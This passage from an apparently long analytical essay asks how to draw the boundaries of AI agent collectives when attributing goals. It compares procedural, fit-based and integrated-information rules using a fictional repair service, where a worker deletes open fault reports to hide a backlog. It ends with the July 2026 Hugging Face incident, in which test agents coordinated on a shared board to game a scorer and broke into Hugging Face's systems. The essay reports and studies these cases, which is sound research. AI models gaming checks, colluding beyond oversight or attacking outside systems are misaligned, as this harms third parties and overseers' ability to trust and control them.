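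The account excludes markets, crowds, and trading programs that happen to buy the same stock, because none of them has a procedure for correcting a joint view. It would also exclude Moltbook as a whole, whatever its agents posted. Lewis-Martin reports that List and Pettit also exclude the rescuers at the beach, who have no single system of beliefs and desires from which anyone could predict what they will do next. He disagrees, because the chain is plainly directed at saving the swimmer and a group need not outlast its task.

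Other philosophers draw the line around those who accept the group's purpose. According to Lewis-Martin, Raimo Tuomela held that two people, John and Jane, form a group agent because they and others take them to be one, and that the same two people could form a painting team, a book club and a band, each a separate agent. Lewis-Martin objects that large organisations rely on people who know only their own piece of the work, and on machines that don't accept any purpose. The instances in the espionage campaign were like those people, since they didn't know what the campaign was for.

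The procedural account has two weaknesses as a rule for AI incidents. First, a group can do harm together without any procedure for reaching agreement, and an investigator who relied on the account would overlook such groups. Harm of this kind is much of what worries AI safety researchers. Second, the procedure can exist in name only. Simon observed that the formal hierarchy of a human organisation exists only on paper. Similarly, a reviewer who approves every patch without reading it is part of the written procedure but not the real one.

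The account also relies partly on goals. An investigator can apply it without knowing which goal the group has, but must still establish that the group forms and corrects joint aims. A group that does this is already close to being goal-directed, so testing it for agency afterwards would add little.

### Where the rules disagree

The table applies each rule to the repair service as described above. It omits the Markov blanket because every group has one. No component falls inside the boundary under every rule. Whether the service forms one group, two or none depends partly on which other messages the investigator collected and whether the candidate includes the rest of the company.

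| Rule | Manager | Planner | Task board | Four workers | Test server | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute control, starting from the planner | Out | In | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Links of more than 20 messages a day | Out | In | In | In | In | Out |
| Modularity, service's messages only | Group A | Group A | Group A | Group B | Group B | Group B |
| Modularity, with 168 or more messages elsewhere | In | In | In | In | In | In |
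| Past predicts future, night to night | In | Out | In | Out | Out | Out |
| Self-maintenance, service alone | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Self-maintenance, whole company | In | In | In | In | In | In |
| Shared procedure | In | In | Unclear | In | Unclear | In |

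## Should the boundary be the one where a goal explains most?

The structural rules give different answers for the repair service and don't show which is right. A fit-based rule instead picks the boundary at which a goal best explains or predicts what the group does, whatever the pattern of messages or control inside it.

The rule builds on Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means predicting a thing by treating it as having beliefs and desires. The *physical stance* means predicting it from the laws of physics and what it is made of. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the two using examples adapted from Dennett. Someone could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but Newton's laws also explain why its path is a parabola. For the neural network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, a mechanical description is a huge list of numbers,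 while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. A thermostat is in between, because "start heating when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

### When is a pattern real?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. For example, a picture of 900 dots might have alternating blocks of ten black and ten white, with a few dots the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, while describing the blocks and then listing the wrong dots takes far fewer. If so many dots are wrong that listing them uses up the saving, the block pattern is no longer there.

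He then turns to goals, using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of trillions of these cells. An observer could predict its moves perfectly by working out every cell at every step. If the observer realised that it was playing chess, they could look for its best move instead, and would often be right with a tiny fraction of the work.

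Every cell obeys the same rule, so nothing at the level of cells marks where the chess player ends. If we draw the boundary by fit, the chess player consists of the cells we must include for the chess predictions to work.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. A *device* description is a rule that takes a system's inputs and gives its outputs. An *agent* description is a goal, plus the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for that goal. Each family of descriptions gives some probability to the behaviour that the observer saw, averaged over all the descriptions in the family. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

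P(agent) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability from the agent family, and D is the probability from the device family. If A is 0.03 and D is 0.01, the system is an agent with probability 75%.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, each move depended on the previous move and whatever was in front of the triangle. In the agent descriptions, the triangle had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. The odds in the table follow from the probabilities they report.

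| Path | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Going straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaching a distant balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Making 100 random moves | Device | 12 to 1 |

The verdict depends on which goals the agent family contains. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device because the only goals on the list were the four balloons, although it could be described as wanting to avoid walls. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device family did better when the agent descriptions had to keep a single goal throughout, but the agent family did far better when they could occasionally switch. An investigator would also have to decide whether to allow switching if the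 manager of the repair service changed its target halfway through the records.

Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system", so their calculation doesn't choose a boundary. It can also attribute a goal to the wrong system. If the experimenters themselves steered the triangle straight to a balloon, the calculation would classify the triangle as an agent, even though the goal belonged to the experimenters. Their evidence is also limited to small grids, as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out.

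### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues apply the idea to groups. They build a detailed model of the members and a simple model in which each group is one agent. They then change the members' preferences and check whether the simple model still predicts what the detailed model does. They used this method in their actor-critic proof and in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total.

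Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution, though each extra unit adds less benefit, and they lose from the world total. In the detailed model, every citizen is a player, and the outcome is an equilibrium, in which no citizen could do better by changing only their own action. In the simple model, the only players are the five countries, whose preferences have the same form as a citizen's.

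Jørgensen and colleagues reduced the citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to translate the citizens' new preferences into preferences for the five countries. They then tested it on 500 other changes. The baseline always predicts the pollution levels from before the change.

| Voting method | How a country decides | Error of the country model | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
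|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) | Citizens report their preferences, payments remove any reason to lie, and the country picks the level with the highest total benefit | 0.062 | 1.254 | Down 95.0% |
| Median | The country takes the middle one of the levels its citizens want | 0.142 | 1.248 | Down 88.6% |
| Random dictator | One citizen, drawn at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | Up 9.3% |

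Under VCG voting, each country acts exactly as a single agent would, because adding up the citizens' preferences gives preferences of the same form. The remaining error must therefore come from the fitting.

Once a random draw has put a dictator in place, the country acts exactly like an agent with that citizen's preferences. The country model fails because it doesn't specify which citizen was drawn. So a model can fit badly because the analyst lacks information, even when the group is following a goal consistently.

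### Were countries the right groups?

Jørgensen and colleagues gave the simple model its five groups in advance and didn't try any others. They present the example as a proof of concept, and it wasn't meant to find the groups. But anyone using the method to draw a boundary would need to know whether it can tell a good grouping from a bad one, and the simulation probably can't.

In the simple model, a country's pollution q is:

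q = α/2 − δQ

Q is the world's total pollution, α measures the country's taste for pollution, and δ measures how far it cuts back as the total rises. The researchers fixed δ for each country and had the network set α afresh for each change in preferences. Suppose δ is 0.4 and the country emits 1.5 units out of a world total of 7.5. Then α must be 2 × (1.5 + 0.4 × 7.5) = 9. If the country emitted 2 units out of 8, α would be 10.4. Some value of α fits any result, so treating the countries as agents does not exclude any result, and the accuracy of the predictions depends on how well the network sets α.

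The network also receives the preferences of all 1,000 citizens when it sets each country's α. Suppose someone shuffled the citizens among the five countries in the simple model but kept the real votes the same. The network would receive the same inputs and have to predict the same five pollution levels. The shuffle could make the estimates of δ less accurate, but different values of α could compensate, so the shuffled model might predict about as well as the original.

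A fair comparison would let each country's α depend only on the citizens assigned to it, and would compare the real countries with hundreds of random regroupings of the same sizes. The researchers would also have to change each citizen's preferences independently. In the simulation, changes within a country shared a common average, so roughly how preferences had changed everywhere could be estimated from a random group of 200 citizens, which would include about 20 from even the smallest country. If the real countries still predicted much better than the random groups, that would be evidence for those boundaries.

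A stronger baseline would also help, since the present one assumes that changing people's preferences has no effect. The new baseline could be a network trained to predict pollution directly from preferences, without any agents in the model. That would be closer to the comparison with devices that Orseau and colleagues make.

### Members who cost nothing

Scoring a boundary by the share of its members' actions that a goal correctly predicts can reward adding irrelevant members. Suppose a goal correctly predicts 60 of a planner's 100 actions. Investigators then add nine timers, each of which sends the same message 100 times, and extend the goal to include sending it. The goal now predicts 960 of 1,000 actions, so the score rises from 60% to 96%, although the timers have nothing to do with the planner.

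To prevent this, investigators can compare all candidate boundaries on the same records by counting the bits needed to describe all the behavior in them, inside and outside each boundary. The timers take few bits to describe whether they are inside or outside, so adding them saves almost no bits.

Suppose two workers each choose one of two faults every hour, and for 100 hours they never choose the same one. Which worker takes which fault looks random. A third worker chooses at random between two unrelated jobs.

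| Description | Bits for 100 hours |
|---|---|
| Three separate workers, each choosing at random | 300 |
| The first two as one agent that wants both faults covered, and the third separate | 200, plus a few to state the goal |
| All three as one agent with the same goal | 200, plus a few to state the goal |

Treating the first two workers as a unit saves about 100 bits, because knowing one's choice reveals the other's. Adding the third worker neither adds nor saves bits, so the rule needs a *minimality* condition. Among boundaries that fit equally well, investigators should choose one where removing any member would worsen the fit.

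Minimality handles interchangeable workers better than a test that removes one worker at a time and checks the backlog. If four workers all take the most urgent task, an investigator who leaves one outside the boundary has to describe its choices separately, which takes extra bits even if the backlog would be just as small without that worker.

A short description of the pair doesn't prove that they have a goal. A mechanical rule, that the second worker takes whichever fault the first leaves, also needs about 200 bits. Investigators could distinguish the goal from the rule by crashing the first worker. If the pair's goal is to cover both faults, the second worker should then try to repair both, while the mechanical rule doesn't predict what it will do.

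### Two boundaries that fit equally well

Minimality doesn't help when two groups fit equally well. Suppose one investigator treats the repair service as an agent that wants a small backlog. Another includes the sales department and treats the larger group as an agent that wants customers to renew their contracts. Both investigators predict which fault the service will repair first on each of 100 days.

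| Result | Days |
|---|---|
| Both right | 85 |
| Both wrong | 5 |
| Only the first investigator right | 5 |
| Only the second investigator right | 5 |

Both investigators are right 90% of the time. They disagree about whether the sales department belongs to the collective, which matters if someone wants to know why the service neglected a small customer's urgent fault.

Dennett argues that more records may not break the tie. Two observers could interpret the same person differently and both predict her well over the long run, while disagreeing about some of her most important decisions. If the days on which each investigator predicts better follow no pattern, neither can use them to improve. Keeping only the highest-scoring of several overlapping groups wouldn't help either, because the two groups tie.

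Boundaries can also differ in how they trade accuracy against effort. Dennett imagines two people betting on what comes next. One uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, and the other uses a complicated pattern and makes few. Both can get rich, and the first may even earn more by placing more bets. Similarly, an engineer deciding within the hour whether to shut down a service might want a rough description of a small group, while investigators with a year might want a detailed description of a larger one.

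### Circularity and new cases

Choosing a boundary by fit becomes circular if investigators then use the same fit as proof that the group is goal-directed. Suppose they score all 502 groups in the repair service, pick the highest-scoring one and report its score as evidence of a goal. Some group would score highest even if none had a goal, and its score is probably partly due to luck.

Investigators can avoid the first problem by requiring the winning group to beat both the other groups and a mechanical description, though perhaps no group will meet that standard. They can remove most of the effect of luck by scoring the winner again on data they set aside while choosing. Neither precaution makes the choice of goals neutral, since investigators who consider only goals about the backlog will tend to find the group that handles it.

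Defenders of the rule can reply that a gerrymandered boundary should fail on new cases, as the grouping of random trading programs did. This is a good reply when the original fit was a coincidence, but some bad boundaries would survive:

- If the programs had bought because they read the same news service, they would go on buying together. Records from more days would support the grouping, and only showing some of the programs different news would expose it.
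- A boundary that leaves out the manager will predict well for as long as he never changes the target. If he changes it only in emergencies, a month of ordinary records won't reveal the mistake.
- Idle members do no harm to predictions, so a padded group passes every new test unless investigators also require minimality.
- A group that broke up after an incident may provide no new cases at all.

New cases are therefore most useful when they differ from the old ones in ways that help distinguish between the candidate boundaries. If investigators suspect that the manager matters, they need to observe days when the target changes.

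### Is there a fact to find?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) is the main case against the idea that one boundary could be objectively right. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Its behaviour may fit all three, and the goal could always be specified in more detail. An investigator can also attribute several goals to the repair service, and each might suggest a different boundary.

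Goal-directedness is even harder to measure in groups, because the usual formal measures assume a single agent in a world that doesn't respond strategically. If two mice compete for the cheese, each has to guess what the other will do, including whether it is bluffing, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. An investigator who draws a boundary around one worker and treats the others as background makes the simplification that Rajcic and Søgaard distrust.

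They also doubt that anyone can settle the question by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This result is weak evidence about goals in general, because the networks were very simple and other ways of reading them might work. But it shows that two systems can do the same job without any obvious internal similarity.

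Orseau and colleagues give another reason to think the answer depends on the observer. An observer with unlimited computing power could turn any agent description into a device description by adding a program that works out the best action for a given goal. The device description would be longer by at most the length of that program, which limits how much the observer gains by describing the system in terms of goals. Observers with less computing power gain more. Even someone who accepted this method would have to decide how much computing power to assume the observer has.

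Dennett rejects Richard Rorty's view that a pattern of beliefs is only in the eyes of the beholders. He replies that astrologers also see intricate patterns, but nobody has got rich by betting on them. Someone sailing off the coast of Maine does better with a nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas, because the chart represents the coast accurately. Millhouse (2021) goes further towards realism, arguing that a system has a pattern to the extent that a short program could interpret the system as having it. A far-fetched interpretation would need a long program, so it would count for little.

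Even if Dennett is right, there may be no single correct boundary. He says that two conflicting patterns can be equally real, and that the choice between them would then be up to the observer. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, arguing that they describe the same facts in different units. Dennett rejects the comparison because two interpretations of a person can disagree about what she will do next, while the two temperature scales never disagree about whether water will freeze. His standard for a real pattern is also low. Countless boundaries might make the service's records slightly shorter to describe, and each would count as real.

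Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. Two investigators who agree on the records, the list of goals and the penalty for complexity will rank the boundaries in the same order, whatever they think about objectivity. They can also both reject a boundary that predicts no better than a mechanical description. If the service alone and the service with its sales department both pass this test, it makes sense to choose by purpose. An engineer trying to stop the service from wrongly closing reports can use the smaller group, and a regulator asking why small customers wait longest has reason to look at the larger one.

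## What if collectives sit inside or overlap one another?

The repair service is a *nested collective* if it sits inside a larger group that also includes the sales department. Most organisations have several such layers. Suppose a firm runs three teams of AI agents, one each for repairs, security and billing. In each team, a planning model divides the work among three sub-agents, which are model instances that take instructions from another model. Leaving aside the market the firm competes in, the twelve agents, three teams and one firm make sixteen candidate units.

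Groups can also overlap without one containing the other. If one person reviews work for both the repair team and the security team, she is a plausible member of each. AI systems can create much more overlap. Hallgren notes that a trading agent may be active in thousands of markets at once and carry information between them. Some of this overlap disappears if we count components more finely. A model that plans for two teams in separate conversations, with no shared memory, can count as two planners. We can't divide the reviewer like this, because what she learns from one team affects how she reads the other's work.

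If several overlapping units pass an agency test, an investigator could keep only one, accept them all, or choose which to count based on the question under investigation.

### Keeping only one unit

The best-known rules for counting only one of several nested or overlapping units come from theories of consciousness. Putnam's *The nature of mental states* (1975, first published in 1967) argued that being in pain depends on how an organism's inputs, internal states and behaviour relate to each other, not on what it is made of. On this view, a well-organised swarm of bees might feel pain as a single creature. To rule this out, Putnam added the condition that no organism capable of pain has parts that separately have the kind of organisation pain requires.

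Putnam thought this organisation probably includes something like a "preference function", which ranks outcomes, so his condition is close to a rule about goals. But his condition would be much too strict if used as that rule. People have goals, so it would imply that no group that includes a person could have a goal, whatever the group's records showed.

In neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, a group can count as the unit instead of its members if it scores higher than they do. The score, φ (phi), measures how far a set of components determines its own past and future states as a whole, beyond what its parts would do separately. It is calculated using whichever way of cutting the set into parts makes the least difference. Two teams that barely affect each other therefore score low as a single unit, because separating them changes little.

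According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), many overlapping sets can have a positive score, but the theory's *exclusion postulate* allows only the highest-scoring one to be a substrate of consciousness. The search then repeats among the remaining components. In *System Integrated Information* (2022), this procedure divides a simulated network of eight units into a group of five, a pair and a single unit. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) explains that versions of the theory before 3.0 allowed the selected sets to overlap. Modularity also prevents overlap, since it puts each component in exactly one group.

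Suppose we could score the firm's sixteen units in this way and that no other grouping scored higher. The scores below are invented.

| Unit | Score | Result of the step-by-step procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Repair team | 0.6 | Wins |
| Whole firm | 0.5 | Loses to the repair team, which it contains |
| Security team | 0.4 | Wins among the remaining agents |
| Billing team | 0.3 | Wins among the remaining agents |
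| Each single agent | 0.2 | Loses to its team |

The procedure leaves three units. But *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (2026) defines a winner as a set that scores higher than every other set that overlaps it. Taken literally, this would leave only the repair team, because the firm outscores the security and billing teams, even though the firm itself scores lower than the repair team. If two overlapping sets tie for the highest score, neither wins. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* raises the same difficulty for a tie between the level of neurons and the level of brain lobes.

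### Does the rule work for goals?

*When is an action caused from within?* leaves open which nodes in a network make up the agent, but suggests using the theory's mathematics to find them. In *A macro agent and its actions*, Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) applied the theory to a simulated creature that catches or avoids falling blocks according to their size and gets 97.7% of them right. The creature can be described as 72 simple logic gates or, more coarsely, as two sensors, three internal elements and two motors. Its score under the theory is higher with the coarse description. They also found a single cause of the creature's whole action only at the coarse level, since the individual gates accounted only for parts of it.

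This is a principled way to choose a level, but it would be hard to apply to an AI service. The calculation needs a table of what follows from every possible state, including states that never occur in normal use. The table has 128 rows for seven on-off elements and would have about 4.7 × 10²¹ for 72 gates. A language model has far more possible states than either.

The theory can also exclude components that matter for a goal. Every part of a unit must affect the rest and be affected by it. The creature's sensors respond only to the outside world, and its motors send nothing back, so neither could belong to the unit. Likewise, a program that delivered approved patches to customers without reporting back would fall outside the repair service's boundary, even though no customer would get a repair without it.

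The main reason for keeping only one unit also applies less well to goals. According to the theory, an experience is definite, so its physical basis must consist of one exact set of components. Goals don't seem to require this. A worker can try to finish a patch while the firm tries to increase its revenue, and neither goal makes the other less real.

### The effect of one ballot

*If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (Schwitzgebel, 2014) describes a strange consequence of exclusion. Suppose an election has so many voters and ballot measures that the country integrates more information than any voter's brain does. Under Tononi's rule, the country would be conscious and the voters would not. Because one score either exceeds another or doesn't, this change would happen at an exact point, and a single extra mail-in ballot could make every voter lose consciousness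 without any change in what they said or did.

The same thing could happen in our firm. If one new message link raised the firm's score from 0.5 to 0.61, the firm would have the highest score, and the three teams and twelve agents would no longer count as goal-directed, although they might behave almost exactly as before. This seems even less acceptable for goals than for consciousness, because one of the main reasons to say a team has a goal is to predict what it will do, and the prediction would be just as good after the change.

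A defender could reply that sharp cut-offs are common, but the obvious example, an election decided by one ballot, is different. We accept that result because people agreed to the procedure, and nobody has agreed to a procedure for deciding who has goals. The defender could more reasonably say that exclusion only identifies the best description, but then the other descriptions can still be true. An investigator would therefore be wrong to stop monitoring the repair team just because the firm's score had gone up.

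Tononi also appeals to Occam's razor, the principle that we shouldn't assume more things exist than we need to. Schwitzgebel asks whether a hydrogen atom is unnecessary once we have counted its proton and electron. The atom has properties we want to explain, and a firm may too.

A rule against one conscious being existing inside another might still be useful if it applied only under certain conditions. *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* (Schwitzgebel 2016) distinguishes such restricted rules from unrestricted ones, which never allow this nesting. *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (Kammerer 2015) defends a restricted rule that a group isn't conscious if it has conscious members who stand in a certain functional relation to the whole. Schwitzgebel replies that this rule may not rule out consciousness even in existing groups.

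The minimality condition could serve as the restriction for goals. It rules out groups with idle members, but it doesn't imply that employees lose their goals when their firm acquires a goal.

### Accepting every level that passes

In *Hierarchical Agency*, a post written as a conversation with Claude, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit observes that agents often consist of other agents, as corporations and states do. He is interested in systems where it is useful to treat at least two layers as agents. His working test, following Dennett, is whether it makes sense to model the collective as an agent. He admits that he has no satisfactory account of what separates a real "superagent" from a set of agents that happen to be together.

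Kulveit thinks AI safety lacks the mathematics to describe nested or overlapping collectives. He wants a *scale-free* theory, which would use the same kind of object at every level. In some models, agents vote and produce a contract. A contract isn't an agent, so these models can't then treat the group as a member of something larger, such as a firm in a market. He also wants the theory to cover cases where one layer has goals about another, as when a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal, and cases where the whole gains agency at its members' expense.

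One difficulty is working out a group's goals from its members' goals. The economist John Harsanyi proved that, under standard assumptions, a group that acts as one rational agent and respects its members' preferences must maximise a weighted sum of the values they place on the outcome. Suppose the repair and security teams share ten hours of server time, and each values every hour equally. If the repair team's goals have more weight, the firm should give it all ten hours. If the weights are equal, any division is as good as any other. A firm that always gives each team five hours behaves predictably, but no weighted sum explains why it chooses that split. An investigator who considered only weighted sums as possible goals would miss the firm's commitment to equal shares.

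A collective can be goal-directed when its members are not, and the reverse is also possible. The actor-critic pair maximises reward although neither part does, and a comment on Kulveit's post describes the opposite case. Two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. In the commenter's model, someone acts with intent if some combination of beliefs and preferences would make their choice the single best one. A player who tosses a coin can qualify, because tossing is best if she believes that her opponent will exploit any fixed choice. But the pair as a whole has no opponent and could directly choose whatever result it preferred. Two coin tosses can therefore never be its single best choice, so the pair does not act with intent even though both players do.

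An investigator who accepts every level that passes can therefore still reject some levels, but may end up with many agents, some inside others, and must then decide which to report.

### Letting the question decide

When a salamander loses a leg, cells near the wound form a mass of tissue that rebuilds the limb. Hallgren asks whether the agents are single cells, groups of cells or the whole mass, and says the answer depends on what one is trying to predict. We could choose between the firm's levels in the same way.

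| Question | Useful unit |
|---|---|
| Which process should we stop tonight to end the deletion of fault reports? | One agent |
| Will the deletions start again if we replace that agent? | The team |
| If we ban this service, will the same people launch another one like it? | The firm |
| Will prices rise if every competitor uses the same planning model? | The market |

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object to Abel and colleagues' view that agency depends on a chosen frame. They say this view makes agency a property of the perspective rather than an objective feature of the system.

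Kagan and colleagues propose classifying systems by how they process information. Class I systems respond directly to their inputs. Class II systems also have memory, but the rules by which they combine past and present inputs stay fixed. In Class III systems, the rules themselves change with the system's own activity. Kagan and colleagues argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all are. They also give a system the class of its most complex part, so if one agent in the repair team is Class III, the team and the firm are too. Their condition can therefore rule units out, but it can't choose between a qualifying agent and the larger groups that contain it.

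Their objection also has less force when we use the question only to choose which unit to examine. An engineer's choice to ask about the repair team doesn't affect whether the team reassigns deletions when someone blocks a worker. The greater danger is that someone with a stake in the answer will choose the question. A firm that asks only which agent deleted the reports will always find an agent to blame. For goals, it therefore seems best to accept every level that passes and meets the minimality condition, and to use the question only to decide which of them to discuss.

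### Counting one act at three levels

Suppose one worker in the repair team deletes 100 fault reports that are still open. We could attribute the deletions to the worker, the team or the firm. If all three notify a regulator, and the regulator adds up the notifications, its database will double count, showing three incidents and 300 deletions. The same problem arises with compensation. If a customer lost $30,000, collecting the full amount from all three would bring in $90,000. Courts sometimes hold several parties liable for the whole loss, but the victim can normally recover it only once.

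Rates can also mislead. One agent in twelve misbehaved (8%), as did one team in three (33%) and the only firm (100%). Each figure is correct for its own level, but pooling all sixteen units gives three out of sixteen, or 19%, which isn't a meaningful rate.

It isn't double counting to charge several units if each one failed in its own way.

| Unit | Failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | It deleted reports that were still open | Remove its permission to delete |
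| Repair team | The planner treated deletions as repairs when assigning work | Change the planner's instructions |
| Firm | It set a target and never checked how the team met it | Audit a sample of closed reports |

An investigator can check whether the charges are separate by applying one remedy at a time. If blocking the worker ends the deletions for good, the charge against the team adds little. If the planner instead gives the job to another worker, the team has a problem of its own. If the firm closes the team and sets up a new one with the same target, and that team also starts deleting reports, the firm has a problem too.

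Nested units can share evidence of goals, because the team's records include the worker's and the firm's include the team's. If only this worker deletes reports, all three units might pass a test for the goal of hiding the backlog, but the three passes would rest on the same 100 deletions. The planner's decision to reassign the job would be new evidence about the team, because it doesn't appear in the worker's behaviour.

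### When members and the group want different things

Suppose the firm rewards each team for the share of its own reports that it closes within a day. Each team can improve its score by passing difficult reports to another team. All three teams then meet their targets, while the difficult reports keep circulating and the firm's total backlog grows. The teams pass a test for having the goal of meeting their own targets, but the firm fails a test for having the goal of keeping its backlog small. If a manager then bans the transfers, and the teams comply and start resolving the difficult reports, the firm has corrected itself, which is some evidence that it does have that goal.

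Conflict inside a group doesn't show that the group has no goal. Kulveit thinks that a human mind can be seen as a group of parts with different aims, and that some people suppress many of their own motivations in a kind of "internal dictatorship". If inner conflict disqualified an agent, many people wouldn't count as agents.

Conflict within a group can make the group's goal easier to detect. If every member of a firm wants higher revenue, we can already predict from their own goals that the firm will seek it, so attributing a goal to the firm adds little. But suppose the security team often wants to delay a release and the billing team often wants to discount it, yet the firm consistently does whatever brings in more money, whichever team objects. We can't predict this from either team's goal, so attributing a revenue goal to the firm helps us predict what it does.

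One powerful member could produce the same pattern. If the manager overrules the teams because he wants a bonus, the goal may be his and not the firm's. Investigators could look at what happens when he is on holiday or after he leaves. If the firm's procedures still lead to the same decisions under someone else, that is evidence that the goal is the firm's.

### When the members change

Integrated information theory scores components in their current state, so the highest-scoring set could change from one moment to the next. *When is an action caused from within?* suggests defining an agent more strictly, as an open system that has stable borders, defines and maintains them itself, and can perform actions that originate inside it. Like the self-maintenance rule, this definition would exclude many AI services that investigators need to follow over time.

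Another of Schwitzgebel's examples suggests a looser standard. He imagines mammoth-like aliens with ten million insects inside them instead of neurons. If an alien's body is badly injured, the insects leave and find another, and the alien later remembers what it thought on the way. Schwitzgebel uses the example to argue that physical gaps between parts don't matter. It also suggests that a group can survive a major change if its memory and coordination carry over. For the firm, we could ask whether what the group learned and undertook before the change still affects what it does afterwards.

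| Change | Is it the same collective? |
|---|---|
| The firm replaces one agent a month, and each newcomer uses the same task boards and works with the others. After a year, none of the original twelve remains | Yes |
| The firm replaces all twelve agents overnight, and the new ones read the boards and finish the open tasks | Probably, if they pursue the same goal |
| All twelve agents stay, but the firm wipes their memories and the boards and gives them unrelated work | No, although the members are the same |
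| The repair team splits in two, and each half keeps a copy of its board | The two halves are new collectives with a shared past |

The answer can differ between levels. If the firm closes the billing team and moves its agents to repairs, the billing team ends but the firm continues.

An investigator can test for continuity by leaving a repair unfinished before the change, with a record that one method has failed. If the new agents resume the repair and avoid that method, the group's memory has carried over.

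Whether a group remains the same collective after a change determines which records investigators can combine. Suppose a group succeeds in 27 of 30 trials, the firm installs a new planning model, and the group then succeeds in 12 of 30. The combined success rate is 65%, but the group succeeded 90% of the time before the change and 40% afterwards. Treating every small change as the start of a new collective can leave too few trials to show much. If the firm replaced one agent a month, 60 trials spread evenly over a year would leave only five for each version of the group.

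The firm might also have an interest in the answer. After an incident, it could shut down the instances involved, rename the team and claim that the group responsible no longer exists. If the replacement instances have the same board, instructions and target, the old records are still good evidence of what they are likely to do.

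## Who formed the collective in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026?

In July 2026, a real group of AI agents raised most of the same problems as the fictional repair service. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can attack software, and intended each agent to work alone on its own task. But many of the agents found a shared channel, used it to organise joint work, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

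*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents behaved. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which studies the risks of advanced AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI working with the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

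Some ExploitGym tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents given those tasks looked for other ways to pass. On the evening of 8 July, one of them posted a request for help where other agents could read it. Six hours later, 76 agents had posted nearly 2,000 messages. Most of the joint work soon went into finding a general way to get a pass from the automated scorer. Some agents expected to find information about the scorer at Hugging Face, and on 11 July hundreds of them began attacking the company. Early the next morning, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

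Published accounts differ about what the attacker was. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before the company knew which model was involved, described one autonomous agent system that acted through many short-lived computing environments. Its later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), counts about 17,600 actions and still attributes them to "the agent". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack to models, mainly one internal research model. Wijk and colleagues count about 700 agents. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from its own platform logs and from logs on a code sandbox the attacker had used, and in such records 700 agents that shared tools and stolen access could look like one.

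### What share of the agents took part?

The proportion of agents that joined the attack depends on which group is counted as the total. Wijk and colleagues give the number of agents OpenAI launched only as "tens of thousands", so the totals in the first two rows are illustrative.

| Group | Agents | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched, if there were 50,000 | 50,000 | 1.4% |
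| All agents launched, if there were 20,000 | 20,000 | 3.5% |
| Agents on the message board, 8–13 July | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Agents already on the board for four hours when the attack began | 533 | Over 90% |
| Agents that joined the attack | About 700 | 100% |

The top rows are better for estimating how likely a newly launched agent was to end up in the attack, and the group of 533 is better for studying how agents behaved once they were established on the board. That group leaves out late arrivals and, it seems, agents whose runs had already ended. Of the other 670 or so agents among the 1,200, only between a quarter and a third joined, and many of the rest probably never had the chance. The last row is the clearest example of a gerrymandered boundary, because choosing the members by whether they joined guarantees the result.

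The count of 533 attackers is also less definite than it looks. An AI classifier read the transcripts and counted any agent that attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly instrumental to the attack, such as looking for stolen logins. Wijk and colleagues add that some of these agents may have taken part only briefly.

### Models, small teams and staff

Nearly all the agents in the attack were copies of two models. About 95% were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Neither model makes a good boundary for the collective. A boundary around the research model would exclude some of the attackers and include every copy that never found the board. Sol produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts that mention the board (10%), so among agents that mentioned it, Sol copies seem to have joined the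 attack about half as often as copies of the research model. Wijk and colleagues don't explain the difference, which could come from when OpenAI launched each batch or how long it let each one run.

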